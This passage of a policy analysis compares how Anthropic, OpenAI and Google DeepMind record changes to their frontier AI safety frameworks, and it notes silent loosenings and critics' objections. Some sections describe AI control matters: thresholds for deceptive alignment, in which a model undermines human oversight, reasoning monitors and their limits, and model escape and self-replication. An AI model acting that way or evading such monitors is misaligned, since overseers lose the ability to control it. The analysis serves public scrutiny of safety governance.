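# Change logs and version notes for the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

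## What the safety frameworks are and where changes to them are recorded

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous abilities it watches for in its most capable models and sets out what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). The idea came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to write one, and four more made the same promise later.

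The frameworks began as voluntary commitments, though lawmakers have since added legal requirements. The frameworks address very large-scale harm. OpenAI, for instance, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other company policies cover lesser harms.

### From threshold to decision

The three frameworks use different terms but work in much the same way. For example, the second edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help to novices (people with only a basic technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same people could do with the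 tools of 2021.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model has crossed a capability threshold. Its biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory procedures. If the scores are inconclusive, OpenAI can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews the results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

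If a model reaches the High capability level, it needs security controls against theft, and OpenAI may not release it to outsiders without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews these protections and recommends release, further testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If a model reaches the next level, Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

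Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places an "alert threshold" a little below each level, because a model might otherwise cross the level between two rounds of testing. An alert leads to a response plan. If a model reaches the level itself, staff must show in a safety case, an argument that outsiders or colleagues could assess, that they have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

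Anthropic used to assign each threshold a numbered level of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the thresholds but relies more on argument. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, base their decisions on this report.

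### Why the wording matters

Editing a single date in a safety framework could decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's biological threshold uses 2021 as its baseline. If OpenAI replaced "2021" with "the current year", a model would have to outdo the AI systems already on sale to count as High, and the threshold would rise each year. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has a similar date in a footnote, where the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

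Rules and definitions also tend to sit in different places. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI committed to release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and to keep developing only those that scored "high" or below. It defined "medium" and "high" in separate tables, one for each type of risk, and described those definitions as speculative and open to refinement. OpenAI could therefore have changed which models it was free to release by redefining "high", without changing the rule, and someone who checked only the rule would have missed the change.

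Each company writes the framework it has to follow. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Google DeepMind sends revised editions to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it does not name. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described that edition as an improvement but criticized its new governance section as thin, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

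There is still a good case for letting developers revise their frameworks, because a company that writes a threshold before anyone has built a test for it will probably get something wrong. METR found an update clause in all twelve policies, and Anthropic and OpenAI both call their frameworks living documents. Researchers at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, discussed Anthropic's 2026 rewrite in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They argued that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice, but they also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

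That worry is reasonable, because the companies read each other's frameworks. OpenAI noted in the second edition of its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind cites both rivals' frameworks in its own.

The harder problem is working out why a developer changed a rule when it did. A rule about dangerous models doesn't restrict a developer while its models are weak. It starts to when a model comes close to the threshold, which is also when the developer has most to gain from loosening it. A revision at that moment might reflect real learning, convenience or both, and outsiders have only the old text, the new text and whatever the company chose to tell them about the difference.

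Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In the 2026 editions, it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and writes that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Someone who had read only the 2025 edition would expect Anthropic to stop in some situations where it now leaves itself room to continue.

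### Where a developer can record a change

There are four places to look: the changelog, the version note, the announcement post and the redline.

A changelog is a dated list of changes inside the framework document itself, so anyone who downloads the framework also gets the list. Anthropic's changelog goes back to 2023 and has an entry for every edition. When Anthropic updates its policy, it has committed to publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect and to record the differences in the changelog. The section on updates in Google DeepMind's framework promises a review at least once a year but does not promise a list of changes. The latest edition does include one, with six items for that edition and only dates for the three before it.

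Developers choose which changes to list in a changelog, so the list may be incomplete. OpenAI's list begins with "Key changes include", and readers cannot tell from it what was left out. An entry may also say little. Anthropic's entry for the 2026 rewrite is two sentences long, and the second refers readers to a blog article.

Any other summary of what changed in an edition is a version note. Anthropic publishes these on a web page about the policy. The page also carries news that isn't in the changelog, such as changes to the separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out Anthropic's safety goals. The two records sometimes differ. For version 3.1, Anthropic listed two clarified areas on the web page and three in the changelog, along with small style edits in both. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent, *Our approach to safety*, lists the four editions and their dates but has no notes on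 what changed.

The blog post announcing a new edition is usually the best source for the reasons behind it. Anthropic (2026) explained its third version in one, and the two-sentence changelog entry points to it. But these posts are also publicity, and they can leave out changes. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists nuclear and radiological risks among the focus areas of a new group, the Research Categories, but does not mention that OpenAI had moved them there from the more closely watched Tracked Categories. OpenAI reported the move in the framework itself, both in the changelog and in a box about the changed categories. Posts and changelogs can also share text. Anthropic's post for version 2.0, as reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, has a sentence promising "a more flexible and nuanced approach to assessing and managing AI risks", and the changelog entry for that version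 opens with the same sentence.

Another drawback of posts is that companies can amend them. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented Google DeepMind's third edition in September 2025, and the post is now marked "Updated April 17, 2026", the date of the next edition. A dated PDF is a more reliable record of what a company was telling the public on a given day.

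A redline is a copy of the new edition with every addition and deletion marked against the old one. It is the only one of the four in which the developer doesn't choose which changes to include, so in principle it omits none. However, it gives no reasons for the changes, and it marks a moved comma the same way as a dropped commitment. After a full rewrite it is close to useless, since nearly every line is new. Of the three companies, only Anthropic links redlines beside its editions, and it does so for five of its eight revisions.

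If a company publishes no redline, an outsider can make one by comparing the two editions, as long as the old one is still online. Comparing them is also how to find silent changes, meaning differences that none of the company's own notes mention.

### The editions

The dates below are the ones each company gives. Anthropic's is the date an edition takes effect, Google DeepMind's is the date it was published, and OpenAI's is the date it was last updated.

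| Edition | Date | How the developer recorded the changes |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First edition |
| RSP 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Changelog, announcement post, partial version note |
| RSP 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Changelog, version note |
| RSP 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Changelog, version note, redline |
| RSP 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Announcement post; changelog and version note refer to it |
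| RSP 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Changelog, version note, redline |
| RSP 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Changelog, version note, redline |
| RSP 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Changelog, version note, redline |
| RSP 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Changelog, version note, redline |
| Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 | First edition |
| Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Changelog, announcement post |
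| FSF 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First edition |
| FSF 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Announcement post |
| FSF 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Announcement post |
| FSF 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Changelog, amended announcement post |

Anthropic's page still showed 3.4 as the newest RSP in mid-November 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, described new rules for monitoring and isolating the company's models during training. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach going beyond the current Preparedness Framework, and that it would "evolve" the framework to match. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement when it referred to the framework. So a developer can change what it does without publishing a new edition of its framework, and then none of the four records need exist.

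The table leaves out OpenAI's similarly named Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, which explains how the company's practices line up with new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI states there that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, so the new document accompanies version 2 rather than replacing it.

### Five questions for every note

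The following sections compare each developer's description of a revision with the revision itself, using the same five questions each time. The questions were written for this comparison. None of the three companies has agreed to them as a standard, and only Anthropic has promised something close to the first item.

1. Does the developer list every substantive change? A change is substantive if it alters what the company must do, when it must do it, which models the rule covers or who decides. Corrections of spelling and layout don't count.
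2. Does it give the old wording as well as the new? Without the old wording, a reader has to find the previous edition to learn what has gone. Anthropic's note on version 2.2 does this in a phrase, by quoting the narrower exclusion that the new one replaced.
3. Does it give a reason? A statement that a threshold now "better tracks" the danger is a description of the goal. A reason would explain what was wrong with the old threshold.
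4. Does it make clear whether the rule became stricter or looser? Verbs such as "clarify", "refine" and "update" fit a change in either direction.
5. Does it disclose what prompted the change? This differs from the reason. A company may have an excellent argument for a longer interval between tests and may also have just missed the shorter one. Anthropic disclosed exactly that in October 2024, when it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late.

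The five questions assess the notes, not the merits of the policy. A developer that loosens a rule and says so plainly does better than one that tightens a rule and calls it an update. Length doesn't matter, since a single sentence with the old rule, the new rule and the cause of the change can answer all five.

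## September 2023 to October 2024: the first editions and Anthropic's first full changelog

All three companies wrote in the first editions of their frameworks that they expected to revise them, but only Anthropic committed to keeping a public record of its changes.

Version 1.0 of the RSP set out an "Update Process". The board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as it still does, and Anthropic undertook to note every update in the document before putting it into practice. A "Version History" at the back had one line, for the initial version. Anthropic expected most updates to be small, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a few tests. It allowed for one exception, in which it might loosen its rules substantially if, say, a rogue state were scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments,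 and would make its case in public as far as it could.

Anthropic had also put its tests into the policy, which made them hard to change quietly. For autonomy, it listed five sample tasks, including building a worm that spreads across badly secured machines and fine-tuning an open model to insult anyone who asks about its birthday. If a model reached the warning score and staff decided the test was too cautious, they had to write a better test and take it through the Update Process before training could continue.

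In its beta framework, OpenAI (2023) expected to update its definitions of risk levels frequently. Its procedure was more demanding than Anthropic's in one respect, because anyone proposing a change had to draft the new text and summarize the evidence for and against it. The proposal then went to the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership, and the board could reverse the decision. But OpenAI promised to show these records only to its board and staff, with redactions, and did not commit to telling the public what had changed or why.

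Google DeepMind promised the least. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called the first edition exploratory and expected it to evolve significantly. In the framework itself, Google DeepMind undertook to review the text periodically and to "publish substantive revisions as appropriate". The company could decide which revisions were substantive, and it named nobody who had to approve a revision. It also listed what it wanted to work on next, including plans that would match safeguards to each Critical Capability Level and protection against AI systems that act against people, so readers can check the second edition against that list.

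### The eleven entries

Version 2.0 of the RSP took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic had expected to make a small update but rewrote the whole document. In the new governance section, it promised to record "any differences" from the previous text in a change log, but the changelog at the back of the document describes only "the most notable changes".

Anthropic's first full changelog has eleven entries, each with its own heading. The table shows each entry beside the rules themselves. Where an entry omits the old rule, the old rule comes from version 1.0. "ARA" stands for autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and keep running without human help.

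| Changelog heading | Rule in version 1.0 | Rule in version 2.0 | Reason in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL definition changed | "ASL-3" could mean a set of safeguards or a model that needed them | It means safeguards only, and each capability threshold has its own required safeguards | Safeguards can fit specific abilities |
| ARA threshold now a checkpoint | A model that passed half of a set of autonomy tasks needed ASL-3 safeguards | A model at a similar level prompts more testing and faster preparation | These abilities would not require ASL-3 after all |
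| AI R&D threshold added | None; AI research appeared only in a sketch of ASL-4 | A model that could replace an entry-level researcher, or dramatically speed up AI progress, needs at least ASL-3 security | AI progress could outrun the ability to evaluate risks |
| Testing for Capability Thresholds | Tests set in advance, with board approval for changes | Staff must argue that a model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and good tests change too often for board approval |
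| Adjusted evaluation cadence | Tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months | Tests after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements | Frequent rounds crowded out thorough ones |
| Less prescriptive evaluation methodology | Tuning worth up to 1% of training cost; a sixfold safety buffer | Effort to match a realistic attacker's; informal forecasts | Specific methods go out of date, and the science cannot support a precise buffer |
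| More outcome-focused safeguard requirements | Lists of specific ASL-3 measures | Standards that the measures have to meet | Room to adapt |
| Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models | Some defence against states at ASL-3; monitoring for distillation at ASL-2 | A list of attackers in and out of scope at ASL-3; no distillation rule at ASL-2 | ASL-2 models are not yet dangerous enough for distillation to matter |
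| Clarified requirements for deployments with trusted users | Red-teaming of ASL-3 deployments, with internal use covered | Access controls and monitoring instead of red-teaming for internal use, safety testing and trusted users | None |
| New Capability and Safeguards Reports | No set form of report | Written reports on a model's abilities and on its safeguards | A fuller picture for decision-makers |
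| Internal and external accountability | Eight procedural commitments | Wider duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer, internal and outside comment, a public updates page | None |

The new test schedule and the loss of the safety buffer belong together, because the old schedule depended on the buffer. Anthropic had intended its warning tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level, and it retested after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly stayed under the warning score in one round could grow to about two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next, so the warning would still come in time.

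Version 2.0 keeps the fourfold interval but has no fixed buffer, so the arithmetic no longer guarantees a safety margin. Instead, staff informally forecast how much better a model might do by the next round of tests. Anthropic said that nobody could yet measure such a buffer with confidence, and it kept the idea as an aspiration. This admission is awkward for the industry too, because five months earlier Google DeepMind had put the same sixfold figure into its own framework, both as a buffer and as the interval between tests, though it described the interval as an aim.

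The change to the 1% rule is harder to judge. In version 1.0, Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if extra tuning costing less than 1% of the original training could bring out the dangerous ability. It now asks what a realistic attacker could achieve with a model whose safety training has been removed. A well-funded thief might spend more than 1% and an amateur would spend far less, so the new rule could be stricter or looser depending on which attacker Anthropic imagines. The changelog entry is accurately headed "Less prescriptive evaluation methodology".

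Anthropic was unusually frank about autonomy in this entry. It wrote that it had set the old threshold partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought such abilities required ASL-3. The old test used tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold if it passed half the tasks. The new checkpoint keeps the two-to-eight-hour task length for software engineering. When a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic aims to have met the ASL-3 security standard "or be close to meeting" it. The entry does not explain what Anthropic had learned about self-copying models in the meantime to change its view.

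In effect, stronger security became mandatory at a higher threshold, based on a model's ability to do AI research. A model crosses the new threshold if it can fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it speeds up AI progress enough to fit two years' worth into one. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms added a further 2.8-fold a year and improvements after training a further 3-fold. Together these multiply to about 35-fold growth a year, so the second condition corresponds to 35 squared, or roughly a thousandfold growth in one year.

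The changelog mentions the end of board-approved tests in the last sentence of the relevant entry and presents it as a matter of practicality. Under version 2.0, staff write a Capability Report arguing that a model is far enough below every threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument holds, and if they decide to deploy the model, they first share the report and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The new rule is also stricter in one way, because if staff cannot make the case, Anthropic must act as if the model had crossed the threshold, even if no test has shown that it did. A heading such as "Testing for Capability Thresholds" does not indicate either change.

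Two entries begin with the word "Clarified", but both describe substantive changes. One concerns distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. This lets a competitor or thief copy much of the existing model's ability without stealing the model itself. Version 1.0 called for monitoring against distillation at ASL-2, the level that covered all of Anthropic's models at the time. The entry discloses that Anthropic removed this commitment and gives a reason, but someone skimming the headings would expect a better explanation of the old rule.

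In the same entry, Anthropic says it clarified which attackers the ASL-3 security standard covers. Under version 1.0, states were not supposed to be able to steal a model "without significant expense". Version 2.0 excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and, among state attacks, covers only broad, untargeted ones. The reason given in the body of the policy is that testing should have confirmed that an ASL-3 model wouldn't add much to what such states can already do. The changelog includes neither the old wording nor this reason.

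Of the five questions, the changelog best answers the one about reasons. Nine of the eleven entries give a reason for at least part of the change. Five describe the old rule well enough that a reader doesn't need the previous edition. The entry on test frequency is the neatest of these, giving the new interval, the old one and the problem with the old one in two sentences. The entries are less clear about whether a change tightened or loosened a rule, because they describe some loosenings only as "adjusted" or "clarified". None discloses an event that prompted the change.

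### What the changelog left out

Several differences between the two editions appear in none of the eleven entries. These are the ones that changed what Anthropic had to do, or when.

- **Cyberattacks.** Anthropic originally defined ASL-3 to cover any model that substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe, and named cyber threats as one of its two areas of interest. In version 2.0, cyber operations are on a list of abilities that need investigation. They have no threshold, and no particular safeguards follow if a model has them.
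- **Biological and similar weapons.** The old definition covered help to any attacker, although Anthropic expected non-state attackers to benefit first. The new threshold is about help to people with a basic technical background. A model that was useful mainly to trained specialists could fall outside it.
- **Money for a pause.** Anthropic had committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could afford to stop training if it had to. That commitment is gone.
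- **The emergency exception.** The imminent catastrophe and the rogue state have disappeared. In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. It no longer had to consult governments beforehand, though it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.
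- **Escape.** Version 1.0 had "containment" measures against two dangers, theft of a model and a model that escapes by itself. The "security" standards in version 2.0 are about malicious people.
- **Interim measures.** If a model needed ASL-3 protection that wasn't ready, the old rule was to pause training. The new rule lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve quicker substitutes that give the same level of assurance. Anthropic set no date by which the full safeguards had to replace them. It also kept a harsher fallback, which includes withdrawing the model or deleting it, and a ban on training anything more capable until ASL-3 security was in place.
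- **The size of a catastrophe.** The figures of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage are no longer in the text, and nothing replaced them.

Anthropic also dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, an omission that caused an argument the following spring.

The changelog entry "More outcome-focused safeguard requirements" is accurate but leaves out some detail. It covers the replacement of a rule that Anthropic would keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days with "any necessary retention of logs". It also covers a less obvious change. In version 1.0, Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models when it measured how much danger its own added, because otherwise every developer could excuse its own model by pointing to the others. The new threshold for weapons still uses the online resources of 2023 as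 its baseline, but the new red-teaming standard for safeguards depends on whether attackers gain much "relative to other available tools", which could be read to include a rival's chatbot.

The changelog also omits changes that Anthropic would have advertised if it were only trying to hide bad news. Version 2.0 requires a yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, and it requires Anthropic to notify the US government if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection. Anthropic also barred itself from using non-disparagement agreements to stop staff raising safety concerns. At most, the changelog's last entry alludes to these changes in a phrase about new governance procedures.

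Because Anthropic rewrote the policy, a list of every altered sentence would have been longer than the policy itself, but the commitments it removed altogether would have fitted on a page. The changelog is best on changes to the testing rules, which the company's own evaluators had found difficult to work with. It is weakest on commitments that had not yet come into play, such as the plan for financing a pause, and outsiders were least likely to notice that these were gone.

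### The four shortfalls

Readers had to look outside version 2.0 to learn what had prompted the changes. Its cover refers them to Anthropic's updates page for supplementary information, where a note headed "Learning from Experience" lists four ways Anthropic had failed to meet the letter of version 1.0.

In the first case, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, having used the extra time to get better performance out of the model. It responded by clarifying how it measured the interval between tests and extending it to six months.

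Anthropic had also replaced the sample autonomy tasks with others it thought better, without updating the policy. It blamed an ambiguity in the policy's text, which it said version 2.0 resolved. Some tests had left out standard ways of getting a model to do its best, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. Anthropic changed no rule in response but began keeping track of such gaps. The tests in one area, which it didn't name, were never designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic had relied on rough predictions, and it revised the policy to acknowledge that.

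In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule after failing, or arguably failing, to meet it, and disclosed the connection itself. That disclosure answers the fifth question well, and few readers would have found out otherwise. The failures are less convincing as a justification for the changes. A three-day overrun might justify a few days' grace, or a rule about when testing must start, but it doesn't show that the interval should double. The changelog makes the stronger argument that evaluators on a three-month cycle spent their time running tests when they should have been improving them. Anthropic disclosed the overrun in a different place, so readers need to see both.

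Anthropic judged that all four cases had posed minimal risk. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better way to track its compliance. Anthropic had conducted this review itself, which was part of the reason it introduced a yearly outside review.

The updates page also held a long description, labelled non-binding, of the safeguards Anthropic planned for ASL-3. Several requirements from version 1.0 appear there as plans, including decoys to catch intruders, sweeps of the premises and rules that no single person can access a model alone. Anthropic still planned these measures, but it had moved them from a document that only the board could change to a web page that it could edit at will.

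### The case for flexibility and its critics

SaferAI, a non-profit that grades AI companies on risk management, published its first ratings two weeks before version 2.0 came out. TIME covered them in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024). Anthropic came first of six companies with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI described as "moderate". SaferAI lowered the grade after version 2.0. Its main complaint was that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and measures with descriptions of what it hoped to achieve, and was in effect asking the public to trust it.

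The most detailed response was *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong forum post by Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments. It prints the old and new wording of several rules side by side, which the changelog didn't do. Asked about SaferAI's view, Stein-Perlman agreed in the post that the policy had become vaguer, that the threshold for AI research was much higher than the old autonomy threshold, and that the rules for releasing ASL-3 models were weaker. He didn't think the security standard was weaker, and he doubted that version 1.0 had ever been as precise as SaferAI claimed.

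Stein-Perlman also found a gap in the new schedule. Anthropic had written that it would "routinely" check whether six months had passed, without defining how often. If it checked after five and a half months and again two months later, a full assessment would not begin until seven and a half months had passed. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that it already required an assessment every six months. Stein-Perlman accepted that this was the intention, but wanted the policy to state it so that he could tell people Anthropic had clearly committed to it. Another commenter pointed out that the old rule seemed to require each round to finish within three months of the last, which is difficult to promise when nobody knows how long a round will take.

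His objection to the thousandfold threshold was more technical. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms and training methods would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before to reach the threshold, not just twice as fast. A company that waits until it has observed a thousandfold increase over the past year will also be progressing even faster by then. The new rule allows Anthropic to act on a projection, which helps with the delay if anyone can make a reliable one.

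One of Stein-Perlman's criticisms turned out to be wrong. Anthropic had attributed its unrecorded change of autonomy tasks to ambiguous wording. He thought version 1.0 clearly made a model ASL-3 if it passed half of the five printed tasks, and that Anthropic had later misdescribed that score as only a warning line. Another commenter found that the threshold applied to a wider class of tasks, with the five as examples. Stein-Perlman withdrew the criticism and corrected it wherever he had made it.

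The commenter still thought the five tasks made a poor warning test. Five tasks drawn at random leave no margin for bad luck. A model that could do exactly half of all such tasks would have an even chance of passing two or fewer, and so of staying under the threshold. A careful outsider had misread the rule, which supports Anthropic on the narrow point and also weakens the picture of version 1.0 as a precise document that Anthropic then blurred.

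Doubts remained about elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. In its note, Anthropic rated the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models as low. Stein-Perlman answered that in its own report on Claude 3, Anthropic had expected substantial underestimation. The Anthropic employee conceded that there had been a good deal of it, but said the models were far enough from the thresholds that this didn't matter. That claim is different from the note's and more believable.

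In the changelog, Anthropic argued that it needed flexibility because fixed tests and measures go out of date. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company drew on risk management in other industries where mistakes have serious consequences. The new reports are modeled on safety cases.

Some critics, including Stein-Perlman, came to accept this. He had at first called the new security standard too vague to feel good about, but changed his mind after a commenter replied that it was more exact than the old one on the points that mattered most, namely which attackers Anthropic had to keep out and how it should check that it could. He wrote that tying a company to particular measures would waste resources, since nobody yet knew which would work best. He still criticised Anthropic for missing a promise, made in version 1.0, to publish a fuller list of its security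 measures once the research organisation RAND had released a report on protecting AI models. RAND published the report in May 2024 and, according to Stein-Perlman, the list never appeared. No entry in the changelog explains this.

If the rules leave more to judgement, it matters more who decides. Stein-Perlman summarised the new procedure as leaving the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. He wanted strong outside auditing, and another commenter asked why the decision didn't belong to the board or the Trust, which are more independent. A second Anthropic employee answered that no outside body could yet carry out such an audit, and that the company had committed to seeking expert feedback and paying for new evaluators to get started. A METR staff member partly disagreed, saying that METR was short of capacity but that companies' willingness to share access and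 information was the bigger constraint, and that Anthropic and the others could do substantially more.

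## February to April 2025: Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's second editions

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of the FSF on 4 February 2025, and OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework on 15 April. Each company presented its new edition in a blog post. OpenAI also put a list of twelve changes at the back of the framework, its first changelog. Google DeepMind explained three changes in its post and two more points in footnotes, but did not list the other changes.

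### Google DeepMind's three updates

In its announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind named three key updates, on security, deployment and deceptive alignment.

Version 1.0 had five security levels but didn't match them to the Critical Capability Levels. Version 2.0 does, using a scale from RAND. It recommends security level 2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. The reason, according to the post, is that anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can remove most of its safeguards, and society might struggle to adapt if models that speed up AI research spread without control.

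In version 2.0, Google recommends these levels for the whole industry and states that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Version 1.0 had no such condition. In the post, Google DeepMind called security a collective-action problem and argued that one company's precautions are worth much less if others don't take them, but it didn't mention that it might therefore hold back its own.

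The old edition had four levels of deployment safeguards. At level 1, a company could release a model with the usual industry protections and red-team it from time to time. At level 2, it had to show before release that the safeguards met a robustness target. At level 3, it needed high confidence that nobody could reach the dangerous ability at all, which Google DeepMind admitted was an open research problem. Version 2.0 replaces the levels with a single process adapted from level 2. Staff build safeguards and write a safety case, which a governance body must approve before general release. In its post, Google DeepMind calls this process "more rigorous" and justifies it by saying that every critical capability warrants it.

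That is true for a model that would have been at level 1. For a model that would have needed level 3, the written standard is now lower, although Google DeepMind argues in a footnote that the level 2 process "extends naturally" to such risks. The approval rule also covers only "general availability", which Google DeepMind defines as public release without significant restrictions on users or uses, so a limited release could go ahead before anyone approved the safety case. The post uses the same phrase but doesn't mention that the old level 2 had no such exception.

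The last update is about deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Version 1.0 listed this among topics for future editions, and Version 2.0 has two thresholds for it. A model reaches the lower one when it understands its own situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that Google DeepMind cannot rule out its undermining human control. The response is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the higher threshold when such monitoring no longer works, and for this the table of responses lists only "future work". The post acknowledges this gap. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), published a week before an AI summit in Paris, led with the new techniques against deceptive models.

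### The autonomy threshold and the testing schedule

Version 2.0 dropped version 1.0's autonomy threshold, which a model crossed if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind didn't mention the removal in its post, but gave two reasons in a footnote to the table of thresholds. It said that the new section on deceptive alignment covers most of the advanced risk, and that its analysis of misuse suggested such a model would need no special safeguards at release and that level 2 security would be enough.

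The footnote is a better record than the post, since it identifies the old rule, links to it and explains why Google DeepMind removed it. The reasons are only partly convincing. The new thresholds measure stealth and awareness, so a model that copied itself openly on a criminal's orders could cross the old threshold without crossing either of the new ones. Version 2.0 also recommends level 2 security for all three of its thresholds on weapons and cyberattacks, and those stayed in the table. If level 2 is adequate for a self-copying model, Google DeepMind could have kept the old threshold and recommended level 2 for it, but version 2.0 recommends no security level for such a model.

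Google DeepMind dropped its testing schedule in version 2.0 without even a footnote. It had aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). Its safety buffer, the same size as Anthropic's old one, was likewise meant to catch a model before it could cross a threshold between tests. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind intends to test its most powerful models "regularly". It still refers to a safety buffer and may test more often if the buffer looks too small, but it no longer specifies the buffer's size.

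Google DeepMind may have had a good reason, such as deciding, as Anthropic had four months earlier, that nobody could measure such a buffer with confidence. Or it may have found the schedule inconvenient, or missed it. The old schedule was only an aim, so missing it would have broken no promise. But without a number in the text, outsiders can no longer tell whether a test is late.

Google DeepMind also softened its language on pausing. Under version 1.0, if a model set off the warning tests before the right safeguards were ready, the company "would" put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching the threshold without them. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a hold. Neither the post nor any footnote mentions this change.

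Some of the omitted changes improved the framework, or at least extended it. Google DeepMind widened the biological thresholds to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which version 1.0 had listed as candidates. The highest threshold for AI research now applied to a model that could automate the work at a competitive cost, rather than at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Google DeepMind also named the internal councils that might approve a response plan. But it removed a threshold for models that help experts with doctorates develop new biological threats, leaving one about attackers with few resources. In its section on future work, Google DeepMind wrote that it had "updated our CCLs and underlying threat models from version 1.0", but it didn't list the updates.

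The document has a page headed "Updates and changes", which gives the date of version 1.0 and links to it. The page also has a list of "Corrections and non-substantive changes", with one entry about an incorrect link to Google's AI Principles. That entry is dated 21 March 2025, six weeks after publication. The page does not list substantive changes. The link to version 1.0 is more useful than the list of corrections, because readers can use it to compare the two editions.

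### OpenAI's twelve items

OpenAI documented its changes in much more detail. Version 2 opens with a section on why OpenAI was updating the framework. OpenAI said its models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks, but it expected that to change soon. It was also releasing models more often, so it needed tests it could run faster. Appendix A lists the changes. In the table, the middle column comes from the 2023 Beta, and the reasons come from Appendix A or, where it gives none, from the body of the framework.

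| Item in Appendix A | What the Beta had | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
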